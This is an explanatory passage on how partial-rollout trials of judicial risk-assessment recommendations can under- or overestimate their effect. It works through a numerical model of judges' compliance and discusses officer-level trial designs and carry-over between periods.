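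In one of their models, the chance that a judge follows a recommendation they would otherwise reject is:

chance of following = *b* + *a* × share of past cases that came with a recommendation

Suppose *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.4, and that always following the recommendations would raise the share of people jailed by 20 percentage points. A judge who sees a recommendation in every case follows 60% of those they disagree with, which raises jailing by 12 points. In a trial where only half the cases come with a recommendation, the judge follows 40% of those they disagree with, so the measured effect is 8 points. This underestimates the 12-point effect of using the tool in every case.

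A trial that shows warnings in half the cases can also overestimate the effect of showing them in every case. This would happen if judges can act on only so many high-risk warnings and heed them less as the number grows. When Raji and Liu simulated other ways of dividing up the Dane County cases, the estimated effect for some groups of defendants changed by as much as ten times. The simulations are based on assumed models of judges' behaviour, so they show only how large the problem could be.

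Imai and colleagues tested for influence between cases and found no statistically significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test could detect an effect of the order of cases, but not of the overall share of cases that came with an assessment, because that share stayed the same throughout.

Assigning each officer to a single condition avoids much of this contamination but makes the trial less precise, because some officers are stricter than others. If officers' refusal rates typically differ from the average by ten points, a trial with 20 officers in each group could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more, however many files they read. The office could instead have each officer spend some weeks on unsorted files and some on the queue, in random order. That removes most of the differences between officers, but an officer's standards may carry over from one period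 to the next, as they did in the feedback experiment with shapes. The office would therefore need long periods and should exclude the first days of each from the comparison.
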